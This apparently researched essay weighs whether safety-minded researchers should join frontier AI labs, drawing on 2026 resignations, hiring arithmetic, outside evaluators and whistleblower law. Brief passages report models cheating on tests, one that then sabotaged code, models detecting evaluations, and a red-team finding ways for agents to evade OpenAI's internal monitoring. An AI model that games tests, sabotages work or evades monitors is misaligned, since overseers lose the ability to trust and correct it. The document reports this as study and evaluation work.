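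Someone judged only on test scores might count a model's cheating as a success. A specialist who recognizes the danger is doing safety work, whatever their job title, and takes that knowledge to the next employer. Competition for these specialists can therefore spread good safety practice along with more capable models. Customers will pay labs to remove the cheating they notice, but each lab has to decide for itself how much to spend on finding the rest.

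## Should a researcher worried about AI risk work at a frontier lab?

In late summer 2026, three Anthropic researchers who thought AI might kill everyone made different choices about their jobs. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8 and left the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed with Coxon about the danger and stayed. Shortly before, Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, had left Anthropic's safety team to join the evaluation nonprofit METR.

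### The arguments of autumn 2026

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but believed they had to get to superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon wanted the labs to agree to slow down, and thought a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

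In his post, Coxon asks other employees to consider whether to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning. *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) instead describes him as calling on them to follow his lead. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners.

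Hubinger replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. He considered the risk from current models low. Nolan compares his figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical answer was 10% for extinction or a similar disaster caused by losing control of AI. The survey question set no deadline, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming. Both figures are judgements, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate them.

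David Robinson resigned from OpenAI the following month. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the company's current rules on dangerous capabilities, according to ifeng's *An OpenAI Veteran's Resignation Letter* (2026, in Chinese). Robinson argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He said this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns*, 2026). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and use several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

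On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create deep learning, made the most direct appeal for safety-minded researchers to leave the labs. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argued that safety work inside the labs isn't slowing the race enough, that shareholders and competitors constrain the chief executives, and that regulation probably won't arrive in time. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He was also recruiting readers for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design.

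OpenAI responded to Robinson by saying it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company also said it would not let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. That week it cancelled the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests. Nolan reports that executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better. They accept that these models' failures can be more severe.

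### The case for joining

The labs often have the most capable models for months before anyone else can use them. Some of the behaviour that worries researchers appears mainly in these models. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it, which makes the tests harder to trust. Outsiders also can't watch a frontier model during training. For example, Anthropic used its own training tasks in the experiment in which a model learned to cheat and then sabotaged code.

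Safety methods also need testing at full scale, because a method that makes a small model honest may fail on a large one. Some jobs exist only at a lab. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). Someone outside Anthropic can criticize those principles but can't decide what the company trains Claude to do.

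Many safety researchers also worry about who would replace them. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes the dilemma of former colleagues, who fear that less conscientious people will take their place if they stop and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. A conscientious person's influence depends on whether managers listen. Suppose a careful employee would report a serious problem 90% of the time, a replacement would report it 50% of the time, and managers act on 20% of reports. Hiring the careful employee raises the chance that the lab deals with the problem from 10% to 18%, but would make no difference if managers ignored every report.

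The evidence on whether managers listen is mixed. Robinson had about as much formal influence over OpenAI's safety reports as anyone could, and still concluded that the culture was broken. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get the computing power the company had promised it. But since that team ended, OpenAI has cancelled a major launch over safety tests, which somebody inside the company had to design, run and report honestly. Lawfare therefore went too far in inferring from the team's end that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

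Staff can also press for change together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. The letter got attention because the signatories worked at the labs, and would have carried less weight if they had all left first.

### The case against joining

A safety researcher may speed up the development they are worried about. Work that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, and the revenue pays for the next model. The labs hope that more powerful models will work out how to make later ones safe, but that hope can justify almost any acceleration. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has expressed this hope, but he also called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky and favored slowing down.

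Respected safety researchers also give a lab credibility with recruits, customers and governments. When Hubinger says that Anthropic is trying its best, people believe him partly because he is frank about the risk. That credibility also made his statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence more damaging than it would have been coming from an outside critic. He could make it with authority only because he worked there.

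Money and loyalty may distort a researcher's judgement. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI. People who resign after their stock has vested face suspicion about their financial interests. Ifeng quotes one commenter who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they held and had sold.

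Bengio's experience suggests that this kind of self-deception doesn't require money. He admits that, as an academic, he spent years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. But Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff usually own the most stock, so owning stock doesn't seem to stop them from noticing the danger, though it could still affect what they are willing to do about it. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race would happen and tried to make their own work as safe as possible.

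Finally, labs hire people away from the organizations that could check them. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith led a team at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that published its reasoning about AI risk so that even readers who distrusted the organization could examine it. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, also joined Anthropic in 2025. The field is small enough for such losses to matter. McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. If that is right, a lab that hired 30 of them from other organizations would take 5% of the field.

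### Would someone else do the job?

A common argument for joining a lab is that someone else would take the job anyway. Whether this is reassuring depends on the work and on how good the next candidate is.

Suppose a new hire contributes 10 units of useful work and the next candidate would have contributed 8. The hire adds 2 units at that lab. To get the effect on the whole field, one also has to count what both people would do elsewhere:

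net effect = (hire's work at the lab − next candidate's work at the lab) + (next candidate's work elsewhere − hire's work elsewhere)

Suppose a lab hires a researcher who contributes 10 over a candidate who would have contributed 8. If the rejected candidate goes to a nonprofit and contributes 5, and the hire would have contributed 6 there, the net effect is (10 − 8) + (5 − 6), or +1. If the hire would have contributed 9 at the nonprofit, the net effect is −2. The best applicant for a lab job can therefore do more good elsewhere.

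These invented figures show how the effect at the lab alone varies with the job:

| Job | Hire's work | Next candidate's work | Difference at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| General engineering, with many good applicants | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| The example above | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Leading large reinforcement learning runs | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| A specialized safety post that would stay empty | 10 | 0 | 10 |

For a reinforcement learning specialist, the seven extra units in the third row would be a large gain for safety if spent on catching models that game their scores, but would greatly accelerate AI development if spent on making coding agents more capable. In the second case, the specialist couldn't excuse the work by saying that anyone else would have done the same. That excuse is weakest for the researchers whom labs pay most, because labs pay them so much for being hard to replace.

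The difference a hire makes varies just as much among safety posts. A well-known team at Anthropic may have many excellent applicants, so even a brilliant hire adds little over the next-best candidate. An unglamorous job, such as monitoring a lab's own AI agents, may have only one or two qualified candidates. Applicants can ask how long a post has been open and whom the lab would hire if they declined, though recruiters may not answer frankly.

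The calculation assumes a fixed number of jobs, but Anthropic and OpenAI have been growing so fast that they might hire both candidates. The new hire would then add all 10 units, for better or worse. If only one is hired, the other may displace someone else, who may displace another person in turn.

When a pre-training researcher such as Coxon quits, the lab can probably find a capable replacement, so the direct slowdown is small. Coxon didn't go to a nonprofit. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew (2026). Such exits add no research elsewhere, and their main effect, on public debate, is hard to predict. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar post in 2024 and roughly 1 million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours, according to Fortune (2026). Future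 resignations may get less attention as people become used to them.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization focused on large global problems, has long given a mixed answer. Its career review *Working at a leading AI lab*, first published in 2023, said that some of these jobs could be very valuable for reducing risk but that others could do substantial harm. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from its job board because the company had treated its safety staff badly and the listings sent it talented people. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI's safety and security jobs, with a warning. Its board now also advertises jobs at LawZero.

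The answer depends partly on the job, but also on how hard the technical problem is. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great to anyone who thinks its methods can solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that. If Anthropic's methods can work, a good safety researcher should probably join the most careful lab. If the problem is much harder, better safety research at one lab won't be enough, and slowing the race matters more. Someone who is unsure can reasonably take a safety job that is hard to fill, but has much less reason to take one that mainly advances capabilities.

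### Working elsewhere

Universities offer the most freedom to criticize, but they have much less computing power and get access to new models later. A nonprofit is often better for a safety researcher who wants to work on frontier systems without building them. METR has advertised research jobs at roughly $250,000 to $450,000 a year, which is high for a nonprofit, but Anthropic's average staff cost of nearly $1.3 million a year is about three times the top of that range.

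LawZero has much bigger ambitions and needs much more money. Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to its work and that it planned to secure billions more. At the rate Anthropic was spending on its staff, $200 million would last about 11 days. Critics argue that LawZero may therefore be unable to match frontier systems in time to matter. It could still produce methods that others use, but Bengio's confidence that it is on a path to controllable AI depends on research that isn't finished.

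Governments pay less than frontier labs. The UK's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 (up to roughly $190,000). Its staff can test frontier models before release and brief ministers directly, which few lab employees can do. But companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, and no British law requires them to.

Some people who leave labs strengthen these alternatives. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in 2024 because he thought he could be "more effective externally" (PC Gamer, *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*). He later founded an institute that works on auditing AI companies. Benton chose METR for a similar reason, arguing that the public won't support slowing AI down while it can't see what is happening inside the labs. Former insiders are especially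 useful in such jobs because they know what to ask for.

### Evaluators inside the labs

New arrangements let a few people work inside a lab without being its employees. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would get access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish.

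OpenAI followed in November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

In an earlier test, two outside researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. The researchers also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors all of those runs. Few employees could point to a clearer result from three weeks' work, though OpenAI may have planned the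 change anyway.

Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators have no legal authority. They can't order a lab to stop a training run, and the lab grants them access voluntarily. Redactions can also remove the most informative evidence, as they did from METR's October assessment of Anthropic. Six people can't follow everything that about 5,300 employees and their AI agents do. Still, this is probably the most attractive new option for a safety researcher who wants access without a stake in the company, if they can get one of the few places.

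### What former staff may say

Leaving a lab is a better way to warn the public than staying if the researcher can then speak freely. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's risks. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees had to accept a lifelong ban on criticizing the company or risk losing vested equity. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

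Within days of Piper's report, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released most former staff from the ban. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had never used it to take anyone's equity. That July, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar bans. He said Anthropic was removing them from its standard agreements and wouldn't enforce old ones against people raising safety concerns. The practice hadn't disappeared, as Google DeepMind's lifetime ban became public in 2026.

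Coxon, Benton and Robinson publicly criticized their industry within weeks of leaving. They could do so without revealing technical secrets, which confidentiality agreements still cover. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for what it called improper handling of sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, objected that the public needed to know what kind of information it was, according to ifeng. Unless they know this, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a serious breach or a justified warning.

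California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report such a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A pre-training researcher like Coxon would probably have to rely instead on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and racing to build superintelligence isn't illegal. The 2026 act also doesn't protect an employee who takes confidential evidence to a journalist.

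In Britain, a contract can't prevent a worker from making a disclosure that whistleblower law protects. A DeepMind researcher could therefore report a health and safety danger to the appropriate regulator despite the lifetime ban. But the law protects disclosures to the press only under stricter conditions, and a general opinion that the company is reckless might not qualify.
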